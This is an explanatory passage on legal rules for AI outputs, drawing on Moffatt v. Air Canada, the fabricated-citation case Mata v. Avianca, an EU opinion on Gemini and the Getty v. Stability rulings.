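Many rules can be applied without an explanation of how language models work. For example, in 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction after buying a ticket, although the airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay compensation.

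Lin notes that the tribunal in Moffatt v. Air Canada rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Air Canada hadn't explained what kind of chatbot it used, and the tribunal didn't need to know, because the result would be the same for a script of prewritten answers, a search program or a language model.

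A rule about outputs can also be better targeted, as court rules on legal filings show. After lawyers in Mata v. Avianca submitted cases that ChatGPT had fabricated, some US judges ordered lawyers to disclose or certify any use of AI. Lin points out that some of these orders regulate "AI use" in general, although the risk is fabricated sources. Such an order might require a lawyer to report using AI to correct grammar, but it wouldn't apply to a colleague who copied a false citation from a website. A duty to verify every citation would apply to both lawyers.

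Copyright and trade mark law can work in the same way. In November 2026, an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested in a non-binding opinion that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. In the Getty case, the copyright claim over the weights failed, but Stability was partly liable for images that carried Getty's watermark. The judge held Stability responsible, rather than the user who typed the prompt, because Stability controlled the training data, as Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* explains.

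Output rules work best when one company controls the whole service and can filter what users see. They are less effective for open models, because anyone can download the published weights and remove the filters, and the developer may never see what the model produces. What the weights contain then becomes important again for the developer's own liability. The High Court drew a related distinction in the Getty case. Downloading Stable Diffusion counted as bringing it into the UK, but using it through a service on foreign servers did not, because the user never received the weights.
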